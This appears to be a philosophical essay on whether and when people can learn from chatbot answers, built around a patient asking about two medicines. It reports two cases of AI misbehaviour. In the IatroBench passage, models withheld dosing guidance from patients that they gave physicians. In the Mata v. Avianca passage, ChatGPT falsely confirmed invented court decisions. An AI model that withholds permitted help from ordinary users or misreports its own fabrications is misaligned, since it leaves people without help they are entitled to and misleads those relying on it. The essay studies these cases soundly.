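A reader could therefore treat a system as an authority on subjects where it has a good record. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that it is competent with drug interactions. If the system quotes a regulator, she can rely on the regulator's authority instead, provided the quotation is accurate.

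A hearer can assess a speaker by how plausible their style is. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language of a subject along with its content. Magnus argues that this test fails with chatbots because their fluency is a poor sign of competence, the same problem that weakened Burge's argument.

This is as true in 2026 as it was in 2023. A model that searches the web can summarise a bad page as fluently as a good one, and if it finds nothing useful, it can answer from its training in the same tone.

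A reader can also ask whether a claim is believable in itself. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see from the thesis's name that two of those names are wrong. Magnus agrees that readers can reject absurd answers from a chatbot in this way.

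Accepting *plausible* answers is riskier. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, she usually signals that she is not just guessing, and that may be reason enough to believe her if little depends on it. Magnus argues that a chatbot does not distinguish between asserting and guessing, so its confident wording is no such signal. Current systems can express uncertainty, though, and tests of AI honesty can measure whether their "probably" means anything. Searching can also give a claim a basis that the reader can inspect. But plausibility alone does not help a layperson with a question like the one about two medicines, since "yes" and "no" are equally plausible to her. And if newer systems make fewer absurd mistakes, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be ones she cannot spot.

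Someone who knows part of a subject can calibrate a source by testing it on that part and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, because it would be a strange coincidence if her knowledge ran out exactly where the hearer's did. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer well about "inductive risk", a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then terribly about the related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. The good answers had led to the bad one, since ChatGPT said it had no information when asked about the thesis on its own.

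Searching helps if somebody has written a reliable page on the harder question. Otherwise calibration can still mislead, because the things most readers know are also the things many people write about, so a model has plenty of text on them to learn from and retrieve. A patient who tests a chatbot on aspirin and paracetamol may get perfect answers, but she learns very little from them about whether it will be right about a pair of drugs that almost nobody has studied.

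A better test would use many questions of the kind she wants answered. Magnus doubts that error rates mean much for chatbots, because the rates vary with the topic and wording of the question, and companies keep changing their products. This is a good objection to a single error rate for all chatbots, but not to the error rate from a recent test of one version on unusual drug pairs with varied wording. Few patients could run such a test, but researchers could.

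**Sampling.** Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe only what more than one supports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once. Magnus also questions why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well would use the chatbot at all. People also turn to chatbots for quick answers and may not intend to look further.

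A system that searches can do some of this work for her. It can read several sources in seconds and find ones she would have missed, which is one good reason to use it. But agreement among sources is valuable only if they are independent. If three websites copied the same leaflet and two chatbots retrieved it, their agreement does not show that the leaflet is right. The reader may not be able to tell that the sources share an origin, especially if the system consulted pages it did not cite.

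Disagreement is more useful to her. If two systems give opposite answers about whether the medicines are safe together, at least one is wrong, and she has a defeater for both answers until she finds out which is wrong. Asking a second system takes a minute and needs no medical training, so it is one of the few kinds of monitoring that almost any reader can do.

Magnus ends with a rule adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people should not trust chatbots unless they have a reason they can explain clearly. This is close to Fricker's demand that a hearer be able to defend her belief. Saying that the chatbot sounded sure and gave a link would not meet either standard, but it would be a good start to say that researchers tested this version on unusual drug pairs last month and it was right 99 times out of 100.

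## Lackey's view that speaker and hearer must both contribute

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether her two medicines are safe to take together. Her pharmacist, whom she has every reason to trust, recommended the chatbot for such questions. The pharmacist's recommendations are usually good, but this one is a mistake, because the chatbot answers yes for almost any pair of medicines. It answers yes for the patient's, and they happen to be safe together. She had a good reason to believe the answer, and it was true, but it seems odd to say that she learned it from the chatbot.

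The philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses a similar case against reductionism. In *On testimony*, she describes to Marshall an excellent informant vouching for someone who knows nothing about wild birds. That person says that albatrosses have the largest wingspan, which is true, but believes it only through wishful thinking. Lackey concludes that a hearer who accepts the claim is not justified, however good the hearer's reasons for trusting the speaker, because such reasons do not guarantee that what the speaker says is reliable.

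Lackey also thinks that anti-reductionists ask too little of the hearer. In her chapter *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006) and her book *Learning from Words* (2008), she defends dualism, the view that a hearer's justification comes partly from the reliability of what the speaker says and partly from the hearer's own reasons for accepting it.

### Lackey's six conditions

Palermos (2011), in *Dualism in the Epistemology of Testimony and the Ability Intuition*, gives the conditions from the book. A hearer knows something on the basis of a speaker's testimony, or believes it with justification, only if:

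1. she believes it because of the content of the testimony
2. the testimony is reliable, or otherwise tends to lead to the truth
3. she is a reliable or properly working recipient of testimony
4. her surroundings are suitable for receiving reliable testimony
5. she has no undefeated defeater for the testimony
6. she has appropriate positive reasons for accepting it

These are necessary conditions, so a hearer who meets all six might still fall short for some other reason.

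Lackey supports several of these conditions with cases collected in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman 2019). Bill trusts Sue so compulsively that no evidence could make him doubt her. When she tells him truthfully that she saw an orca, he believes her but fails the third condition. Pierre, who is new to Chicago, asks Zoe the way to the Sears Tower. She knows and tells him, but everyone else nearby is a liar or incompetent, so he fails the fourth condition. A patient who picks a health chatbot at random from an app store and happens to get the only good one is in much the same position. She would be better placed if she always used that chatbot and would not have turned to the others.

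The fifth condition covers both the doubts the hearer has and those she ought to have, given the evidence available to her. Lackey is stricter than Herbert, who counts only defeaters that the hearer has. On Lackey's view, a patient who refuses to look at a warning about her chatbot's drug advice is still subject to the defeater.

Lackey's sixth condition requires the hearer's reasons only to make accepting the testimony "rational, or at least, not irrational", whereas reductionists require those reasons to justify her belief by themselves. For a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, it may be enough that he looks like a local. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weaker requirement is also meant to let young children learn from their parents.

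Faulkner (2009), in a review of *Learning from Words*, argues that dualism is a sophisticated form of reductionism. A reductionist could also say that reasons fully justify a belief only when they connect the hearer with reliable testimony. The hearer in the bird case would then be reasonable in a weak sense but not justified in a strong one. This distinction is useful whatever we call the view. The patient with the bad chatbot held a reasonable belief, and she lacked justification only in Lackey's stronger sense, because the chatbot would have said yes anyway.

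### Learning from statements

Lackey rejects the traditional picture of testimony, on which a speaker can give a hearer knowledge only if the speaker has it. She compares that picture to a bucket brigade, in which nobody can pass on a bucket of water without first having one. On her *statement view*, a hearer can gain knowledge by understanding and accepting a reliable statement, even if the speaker's own belief is false, unjustified or missing.

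Lackey's best-known case, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is about a teacher called Stella. Stella is a devout creationist who believes that evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She prepares careful notes from reliable library books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella does not know that this is true, because she does not believe it, but her pupils believe her and apparently come to know it from her.

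In Lackey's medical version of the case, a doctor's daughter is diagnosed with autism shortly after her vaccinations, and in his grief the doctor stops believing that vaccines and autism are unconnected. When a patient asks, he still says there is no connection, because he knows the evidence best supports that answer. It would be strange if the patient could learn this from a colleague who believes it but not from him.

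In the case of the consistent liar, Bertha has a brain injury that makes her lie about the animals she sees. A surgeon who cannot repair the damage secretly adds a second lesion to make her errors regular. Now, when she sees a deer, she nearly always believes it is a horse, but lies and says it was a deer. She does the same with giraffes and owls, so her two faults cancel out. Henry, unaware of this, believes her when she says there is a deer nearby. Unlike Stella, who understood the evidence and wanted to report it accurately, Bertha is neither competent nor sincere, the two things that make a speaker trustworthy on Fricker's account. Her statements are still reliable, and Lackey thinks Henry can gain knowledge from them.

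Faulkner agrees that someone could learn about deer from Bertha, but only by finding out that her reports match the facts and then relying on her like a thermometer. That would be ordinary inductive knowledge. Graham and Bachman give the reply that defenders of such cases make, which is that Henry has not studied Bertha's record. He takes her at her word, and his state of mind would be the same if the speaker were honest. This seems right about Henry, though people may reasonably differ on whether such a contrived case tells us much about normal testimony.

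If Lackey is right about Stella, a system without beliefs could still pass on knowledge. But Stella lacks only one relevant belief, and her statements are reliable because she can follow a biology book and tell good evidence from bad. If a language model had no beliefs at all, something else would have to make its statements reliable, such as its training or the documents it retrieved. Bertha's case suggests that reliability from such a source could be enough to pass on knowledge. It also shows that this reliability might be fragile. One more change to her brain could make her wrong every time without making her sound any different, and a developer's update could do the same to a chatbot.

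Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, is more pessimistic. Suppose a friend always understates how much he sleeps. If he says he slept three hours, you can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and just picks a low number, you can't infer anything about his sleep. Landes thinks language models are just as indifferent to the truth, and recommends using them only for things people can check themselves.

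A model's statements can depend on the truth even if the model doesn't care about it, just as an accurate clock's reading depends on the time. A model that has just retrieved an accurate leaflet may say that two medicines are dangerous together because the leaflet contains that warning. On the statement view, the test is how dependably this happens.

Lackey does not extend her view to machines in these works. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points out that part of her definition of testimony seems to fit a chatbot, since it covers communication that a hearer reasonably takes as conveying information. But Lackey also writes that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives. One can still ask whether an AI answer meets her conditions of reliability and good reasons, but an answer that meets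 them may not count as testimony in her sense.

### The textbook behind the teacher

The main objection to the teacher case is that Stella's pupils get their knowledge from the biologists and textbook writers she relied on. Faulkner grants that Stella is the source of their belief, and that the belief is knowledge, but denies that she is the source of the knowledge. On his view, she connects the children to someone else who knows. The bucket brigade model then needs only a small change, which is that not every speaker in a chain has to have the knowledge, as long as somebody earlier does.

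Lackey finds it implausible to deny that Stella is the source of the children's knowledge. As Carter and Nickel explain her position, the children learn because what Stella says is reliable. Her library research helps to make her words reliable, but the children can learn from them without knowledge being passed down from her sources. Faulkner thinks Lackey confuses the source of a belief with the source of knowledge. The original case can't settle the dispute because it contains both a reliable statement and a knowledgeable author.

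So philosophers have looked for cases in which no earlier source already has the knowledge. Graham and Bachman describe one in which a creationist teacher finds a fossil on a school trip. He correctly works out from evolutionary theory that the creature lived there millions of years ago and tells his class, though he does not believe it himself. The children seem to be the first people to know. Burge replies that the necessary knowledge is spread along the chain of testimony, because other people know what fossils of this kind show.

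Carter and Nickel go further by imagining three devout physicists whose religion is incompatible with the existence of a certain particle. One observes the particle and submits a paper. The other two repeat the experiment as referees and confirm the result. None of the three believes it, and neither does Stella, who teaches it in an elective physics class. Her students can apparently still learn that the particle exists. If so, the chain of testimony needs good evidence and careful methods, but no one in it has to believe the conclusion.

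A cited source can support an AI answer as the textbook supports what Stella says. If a system retrieves a study of the patient's two medicines and reports it accurately, the answer traces back to researchers who know the result. If the system instead combines a leaflet about one medicine with a web page about the other, it is closer to the teacher with the fossil, because each author knows part of what is needed but only the system has put the parts together. That teacher understood fossils well enough to do this correctly, so the patient's belief depends on whether the system can do the equivalent with medicines.

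If software attached the link after the system had written its answer, then on Faulkner's view the reader's knowledge cannot have come from the linked source. On Lackey's view the source could still matter if the system searched for support before the reader saw the answer and removed the sentences it found no support for, because the remaining statements might then be more reliable.

Another reply to the teacher case, which Carter and Nickel attribute to Sebastian Kletzl, is that Stella is telling her pupils what the experts say. If challenged, she would point to the textbook, so "humans evolved from *Homo erectus*" is short for "according to biologists, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*". Stella knows that biologists say this, so she passes on only what she knows. Some AI answers explicitly report a source, as in "the study found no interaction". But a plain "yes, you can take them together"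 with a link beside it does more than report a source, and a patient who reads it will probably form a belief about her medicines, not only about a study.

The developer is more like the school. The philosopher Robert Audi objected that a teacher like Stella might teach anything the school required, true or false. If so, her word alone is not a safe basis for belief. If the pupils also know that the school requires only truths, they have a safe basis, but they are no longer relying on her testimony alone. A language model's answers likewise depend on what its developer trained it to produce, so a patient might want to rely on the developer instead.

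However, a school chooses its curriculum and can check whether evolution belongs in it. A developer usually has not checked what its chatbot told this patient, and may have no one on staff who knows whether the two medicines are safe together. It can vouch for the general process by testing the system and correcting faults, but it does not supply the knowledge behind each answer.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. A hospital that had pharmacists approve every answer from its chatbot would meet this standard, but a company that tells users to check important answers comes closer to declining responsibility. Lackey's conditions do not require anyone to accept responsibility, and an answer could be reliable even if nobody did. But knowing that a company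 would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes could give a patient a positive reason to trust the answer.

### When an AI answer is reliable

A single answer is either right or wrong, so calling it reliable means that answers of its kind are usually right. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the kind the generality problem. "Everything this chatbot says" is too broad, because it mixes answers about drug interactions with answers about recipes. "Its answer to this exact question at this moment" is too narrow, because it covers only one answer, so its reliability can only be 100% or zero.

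The topic is often enough to judge whether a human speaker is reliable. People trust an accountant about tax without asking how they should phrase the question. With a language model, reliability also depends on the phrasing. Suppose a system says yes when the patient asks "Can I take these together?" and also says yes when she asks "Is it dangerous to take these together?" At least one answer is wrong, and the system may simply be agreeing with whatever the question suggests. If she asked only one of these questions and got the right answer, it was by luck.

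The kind should therefore include the ordinary ways she might have asked about such medicines, but not other topics or other versions of the system.

Even a high score on the right kind of question may not be enough. Graham and Bachman recount Lackey's case of Jill, who tells Phil that she saw an orca. She did see one and knows about whales, but she would have said so even if she hadn't, to promote a whale-watching business. Lackey denies that Phil gains knowledge from her. Now suppose, with invented figures, that 90 out of 100 pairs of medicines are safe together. A chatbot that says yes to every pair is right 90 times, but like Jill it would have said the same thing whatever the facts were. Another chatbot says yes to 85 of the safe pairs and one of the dangerous ones, and no to the rest. It is right 94 times, only four more than the first, but when it says yes it is right 85 times out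 of 86, and the patient has much more reason to care about that figure.

### The alien notebook and an ordinary user's reasons

Lackey uses the example of an alien's notebook to argue that reliability is still not enough. Sam sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It seems to be a diary in English, and the author writes on the first page that tigers have eaten some of its fellow aliens. The book really is a diary, the author is reliable and the statement is true. Sam has no evidence that it is false, but he knows nothing about these aliens. For all he knows, they think it normal to deceive strangers, their "diaries" are science fiction, or their language looks like English but uses "not" to affirm things. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for Sam to believe the diary. She concludes that a hearer needs positive reasons as well as a reliable statement and no defeaters.

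Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* replies that Sam does have a defeater. As an adult, Sam knows many ways testimony can go wrong, and he knows he has no experience of aliens that would let him rule those out. He should therefore doubt the diary even though he has no evidence against its author. Perrine thinks Sam could have gained knowledge from the book if he had simply found it in the forest and taken it for a human diary. So an anti-reductionist can agree with Lackey about the original case without accepting that hearers always need positive reasons.

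Perrine's reply is a good defence of anti-reductionism, but it does little to justify someone's belief in what a chatbot says merely because it writes well. Fluent text from a source she knows to be of an unfamiliar kind is not enough to justify her belief, either because she lacks a positive reason for it or because she has a defeater.

Chatbots are less mysterious than aliens, though. A few minutes' use shows that a chatbot's "no" means no, and most people know that companies build these systems to answer questions. But a new user cannot so easily rule out the worry about science fiction, that text in the form of a factual report may have come about in some other way, as with an invented clinical guideline.

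Lackey describes three kinds of evidence that hearers can use. They can learn which contexts are reliable, as when they trust an astronomy lecture more than an astrology lecture. They can learn which kinds of statement are reliable, since people are usually right about what they had for dinner but less reliable about their children's achievements. They can also learn which kinds of speaker are reliable, such as accountants on tax.

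An ordinary chatbot user has some evidence of each kind, but often not the evidence she needs. Context helps her more when she is using a hospital's own service than when she is using a general chatbot, which may write a fairy tale and advise on a drug dose in the same window. The chatbot's recipes may have worked for her for years, but given what Magnus found with ChatGPT, that is little reason to trust it about drugs.

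Suppose instead that she has asked the system about her prescriptions several times before, and her pharmacist later gave the same answer each time. A handful of cases is poor evidence of a low error rate, but it may be enough to make believing the next answer "not irrational", which is all Lackey asks of the hearer. Fricker would want her to know more about the system's competence before believing it.

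This makes Lackey's standard easier for patients to meet than Fricker's but harder for them to apply. Two patients with the same modest experience could ask different systems about the same medicines and get the same correct "yes". If only one system is reliable on such questions, only the patient who used it is justified in Lackey's sense. Neither patient can tell from her own experience which of them is justified, but someone who had tested both systems could tell them.

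## The view that AI systems do not testify

Some philosophers hold that chatbots, like thermometers, don't testify. A hospital that compared two chatbots on drug interactions would be treating them much as it treats thermometers. These philosophers think that someone who believes a chatbot's answer is reading an instrument, or using a third kind of source, besides testimony and instruments, that needs its own theory.

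### What a speaker adds by vouching

The clearest reason for excluding machines comes from the assurance view, which the philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defended in 2005. On this view, a speaker who tells you something provides evidence and also vouches for it, accepting that she will have to answer for it if she is wrong.

Moran argues that people's words would be poor evidence if they were only evidence. A detective would stop relying on a footprint if he learned that someone had left it for him to find. Speakers also choose their words deliberately, to be believed, yet hearers don't normally hold this against them. Moran argues that this is because a speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, while someone who plants a footprint does not. Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust, which the hearer can accept or turn down.

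Suppose a patient sees her pharmacist swallow two medicines together. This is some evidence that the combination is safe, but if the patient then takes both and becomes ill, she has no complaint against the pharmacist. If the pharmacist had told her that she could take both, she could demand an explanation.

Jennifer Lackey objects to the assurance view on the grounds that eavesdroppers can learn just as well. Another customer who overhears the pharmacist has as much reason to believe her as the patient does, even though she gave her assurance only to the patient. An ignorant speaker also doesn't make a claim more likely to be true by vouching for it. So the assurance view may explain who can complain about a false statement better than it explains why a hearer should believe a true one. Vouching can still be evidence, because people tend to be more careful when they will be held responsible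 for what they say.

A chatbot can write "I'm confident that you can take these together", but it has no licence to lose and cannot compensate anyone. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore to test whether language models at least recognise what vouching requires. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because the speaker would be vouching for the first half and then denying that they believe it. The oddness disappears if a pupil reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second as her own comment.

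The researchers gave 12 models 200 sentences of this kind. All but one of the models ranked the sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences but above contradictions. The models also accepted the sentences far more often when the speaker was reading aloud, by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on. But their judgments about what another speaker might mean did not match their own answers about what they could say in the same situation, and some models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. A model's correct use of "I believe" is therefore weak evidence that it is committing itself, though this doesn't prove that a model cannot vouch for anything, since a person can know a rule from a textbook and also follow it.

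### Intention, responsibility and trust

Freiman finds three assumptions behind the usual view that machines do not testify: that a testifier must intend to testify, that others must be able to assess her as a responsible agent, and that they must be able to trust her. Freiman agrees that AI systems meet none of these requirements, but thinks philosophers can still analyse what people learn from these systems.

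Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", because they only sound like a person making statements. Yet she accepts that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has her basis for believing it. Freiman adds that human testimony does not always need an intention to inform anyone. People learn from Sylvia Plath's diaries, for example, although she did not write them for the public. The example counts against the view that testimony requires a speaker to address an audience. But it may not extend to chatbots, because Plath presumably meant what she wrote, and perhaps nobody means a chatbot's "yes".

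The requirement of responsibility is harder to avoid. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. Freiman accepts this and assigns the responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system. But there may be many of them, including engineers, managers and the hospital that offers the chatbot to its patients. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of "many hands", and Freiman leaves open how to divide the responsibility.

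Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. Annette Baier argued that trust can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing can only be disappointed. A shelf that falls down has not betrayed the person who put her books on it. Karen Jones concluded that people cannot genuinely trust machinery. Freiman again answers by pointing to the people involved, as when someone trusts a bridge because she trusts those who built and maintain it. This comparison gives less reason to trust chatbots, because engineers inspect the actual bridge, whereas developers seldom check individual answers.

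In 2023, Freiman proposed a third category, the *technology-based belief*. It comes from a nonhuman source, as an instrument reading does, but its content is in sentences, as with testimony. Freiman later developed this into "AI-testimony", which has three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one, an AI must generate it without another person's direct involvement, and receiving it must feel similar to hearing from a person. A phone that reads out a brother's text message fails the second condition, because the brother wrote it.

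Under Freiman's definition, AI-testimony becomes knowledge if the proposition is true. Taken literally, this condition is far too weak, because a chatbot that says every pair of medicines is safe to combine would give a patient knowledge whenever her pair happened to be safe. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, makes the related complaint that nobody has worked out when technology-based beliefs are justified. The new category describes the source accurately, but the patient cannot use it to decide when to believe that source.

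### Reading an answer like a clock

According to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has some proper basis for assuming so, such as having seen it give good results or heard from others that it does.

Iizuka replaces the first requirement, reliability, with stability. A man who sets his clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late can still tell the time from it because he knows to subtract ten minutes. He couldn't do this with a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. An instrument therefore has to respond to the world consistently, and its user has to know how to interpret it.

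People can also treat one another as instruments. The investor Joseph Kennedy supposedly sold his shares after a shoeshine boy told him to buy, because he took the boy's enthusiasm as a sign that prices would soon fall. Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by how the hearer interprets the answer. A hearer who takes it at face value regards its source as a testifier, while one who interprets it as a reaction to the world regards the source as an instrument. ChatGPT, for example, often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A translator who had noticed this could correct the word and still use the rest of the translation.

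It is easier to treat a chatbot this way than a person. Asking a pharmacist the same question twenty times in slightly different words would be rude, and what you learned about her would help few other people. Millions of people can test the same chatbot and share what they find. If they found that it warned against nearly every combination of medicines, a patient could largely ignore its warnings but still learn something from an answer that a combination was safe.

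Most patients don't know a chatbot's quirks, however, and take its answer at face value. Iizuka calculates how much they could gain by filtering out false answers. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's answer is true, and *b* the probability that the reader judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of accepted answers that are true is then:

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

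If the AI is right 60% of the time and the reader judges correctly 90% of the time, this is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. A reader with good judgment can therefore form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source. But if a patient is no better than chance at telling good drug advice from bad, *b* is 50% and the result stays at 60%. Iizuka does not claim that readers judge well, and notes that people who unconsciously treat an AI as human may look for the wrong signs.

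### Chatbot talk as make-believe

Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that chatbots' output is literally meaningless, which is a stronger claim than that chatbots do not testify. Leading theories of language tie meaning to things that chatbots seem to lack, such as an intention to communicate, the freedom to follow or break a social convention, and the right causal connection to whatever the words refer to. Yet people plainly learn from chatbots, as when someone asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou".

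Mallory's solution is that users play a game of make-believe. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience imagines that it is a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Users likewise imagine that the text on the screen is someone's reply. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought such users were deluded. Mallory thinks she may have been no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

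Games like this can also teach people facts. Someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by hearing that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, without believing that Italy is a boot. Mallory compares chatbots with pocket calculators, which don't mean anything by the marks they display. People still treat the marks as answers, and can rely on them because they regularly match the correct results.

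Mallory leaves it to studies of each system to determine whether a chatbot's output matches the facts that regularly. The make-believe account therefore gives the patient no reason to believe or doubt the answer about her medicines, which she will actually take even if the conversation is make-believe.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the simpler view that chatbots' sentences have meanings and can be true or false, even if a chatbot performs no speech act and means nothing by what it produces. This view fits the medicines case better, because the patient worries that "yes, you can take them together" might be false, and that worry would make little sense if the sentence were meaningless.

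### Whether language models believe anything

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc deny that a language model has any internal mechanism for "forming, holding, or revising beliefs". They describe a model's word-by-word writing as a walk through a network of words. The same process produces true and false sentences, and in their view nothing inside the model marks the difference. They say that a model must always produce something and that its "I'm not sure" is just more text, whereas a person can notice that she is unsure and withhold judgment.

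Quattrociocchi and colleagues think better accuracy would not solve this problem. Even if every answer were correct, users would still get conclusions that nobody had reached by weighing evidence. They also think that searching the web makes a system more convincing but no more knowledgeable.

Their account of how models choose words is broadly right, but it doesn't follow that models have no beliefs, because predicting the next word well may require keeping track of facts. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points to the Othello model that Magnus also discusses. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the board, its output changed too, so it was using that representation. Reynolds cautions that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves fully determines the position. The text written about a patient's medicines does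 not determine the state of her body in this way.

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if assuming so predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested more directly how well this assumption predicts the behaviour of language models. In one of their three settings, models received the health records of 500 people and had to judge who should have a test for chronic kidney disease. The researchers gave the models 16 different prompts about each person. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and others offered a bet. From a model's answers to some prompts, the researchers inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used this to predict its other answers.

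Across the three settings, the predictions for the most capable models ranked their answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. This is good evidence against the claim that a capable model merely produces one plausible sentence after another, since its "yes" fits the odds it would accept on the same question. However, a model can be consistent and wrong about every patient. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs changed as it reasoned, so it may sometimes be better to attribute a belief to a single conversation than to the model as a whole. Even if the model in a patient's conversation believes that her medicines are safe together, it has not accepted responsibility for the consequences.

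### Trustworthiness without a speaker

Reynolds takes the middle position that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". Pharmacists, researchers and editors have spent decades correcting one another's mistakes about common medicines, and a model trained on their writing can benefit from those corrections. But this training does not make the model a speaker who takes responsibility for what it tells a patient.

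This inheritance has limits. A model trained on propaganda inherits text that people revised to persuade rather than to get the facts right. Reynolds also expects models to pick up general patterns better than exact quotations, identifiers and lists of authors, which would help explain invented guidelines. After training, new findings cannot reach the model without a live connection such as a search tool.

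Reynolds predicts that searching will help with questions that written records can answer, but not with those that need a measurement. A search could find what the guideline says about the patient's two medicines, though not how well her kidneys are working today, which may determine whether the dose is safe for her. Reynolds proposes an experiment to test this prediction but does not report running it.

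Other researchers have tried to say what makes an AI system trustworthy without deciding whether it has beliefs. Philosophers commonly require a trustworthy speaker to be competent and responsive to the people who depend on her. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, turn these requirements into conditions on the system. On their account, it must be accurate, signal its limits in a way users can act on, let them inspect and challenge the basis of its output, and treat them as people with knowledge of their own. A system that fails one condition cannot make up for it by doing very well on another.

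A system that met these conditions might tell the patient that it had found no study of her two medicines together, and that she should ask a pharmacist before taking the second. It would have to stand by this answer if she pressed it for a yes, unless she gave it new information. Users need to understand such refusals. Karnatak and colleagues describe a system for development professionals that declined 40% to 70% of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on. Users took this as a sign that the system was not very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to see a refusal as a judgment about the evidence.

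Researchers can test whether models meet the requirement to take users seriously. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, in which models received 22 clinical cases both as a patient's question and as a physician's. Five models gave the physician more complete guidance on the same facts. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was only referred elsewhere.

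The philosopher Billy Wheeler suggested in 2020 that a machine can be a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that ChatGPT could do this. The models in IatroBench did seem to withhold information depending on who was asking, though a separate safety filter could have caused some of the refusals. Such withholding might make the models testifiers, but it would also give the patient a reason to trust them less.

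In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, likewise judge AI systems by what they do. They want a system to be able to state when its conclusion would no longer hold. For example, "Yes, unless your kidney function is reduced" gives a patient something to check, unlike a plain "yes".

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, would go further and restrict when a system may give a flat yes or no. In high-stakes areas, it would need a certificate showing what entitles it to that answer. Auditors could check the certificate, and the public could contest it. Without one, the system would have to answer "Undetermined". That would mean only that the system is not entitled to a verdict; there could still be a fact about whether the medicines are safe together.

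Such proposals rely on properties that outsiders can examine instead of a speaker's sincerity, which is an advantage when people disagree about what a model believes. But even if a system had all of these properties, an injured patient might still have nobody to hold responsible. The assurance view is right that this would be a loss, and only people or institutions can remedy it, for example if a hospital agrees to take responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

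### What changes for the patient

If the chatbot is an instrument, the patient needs evidence that it is calibrated. Someone should have compared its answers about pairs of medicines like hers with a good reference, and repeated the comparison after each major update. If it is a testifier, she can instead ask whether it is competent and sincere, and she can blame it if it misleads her.

A pharmacist who answers "yes" when asked "Are you sure?" puts more of her reputation at risk, and she may look up the answer first. When an instrument repeats its answer, that is just another reading, and the fault that produced the first may also have produced the second. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it said they were, as Karnatak and colleagues recount. The court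 sanctioned the lawyers and their firm.

The two views also call for different responses to a wrong answer. People can recalibrate an instrument, withdraw it or warn others about it, but it would make no sense to demand an apology from it. A patient who wants an explanation or compensation has to go to the hospital or the developer.

Before she takes the pills, however, the two views mostly lead to the same advice. Fluent wording is not evidence that the answer is right on either view. A recent test of this version on unusual pairs of medicines would be evidence of calibration if the chatbot is an instrument, and of competence if it is a testifier. Without such a test, a cautious follower of either view would send her to the pharmacist. The views can differ about a patient who knows nothing about the chatbot's record and has no particular reason to doubt it. An anti-reductionist might let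 her believe it by default if it is a testifier, but not if it is an instrument, because nobody has a default right to believe a gauge without some reason to think it works.

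## What a citation can add to a reader's justification

A patient who knows nothing about a chatbot's record may still be more inclined to believe its "yes" if the answer links to a clinical study. A citation can do three things for her:

- give her evidence to inspect
- pass responsibility for the claim to a named authority, such as the researchers
- signal that the system took care over the answer

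Each of these can improve her justification, but each can also seem to improve it when it does not.

### Evidence to inspect

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), which is about how AI systems should weigh what users tell them, distinguishes verification from testimony. Anyone who can follow an argument can judge whether it is valid without knowing who wrote it. But people who cannot inspect the grounds for a claim should consider whether its source has expertise or a motive to deceive. The distinction applies equally to a user weighing what an AI system tells her. If the system says that a regulator's leaflet lists her two medicines as safe together, she can read the leaflet herself, and then she no longer has to trust the system about what the leaflet says.

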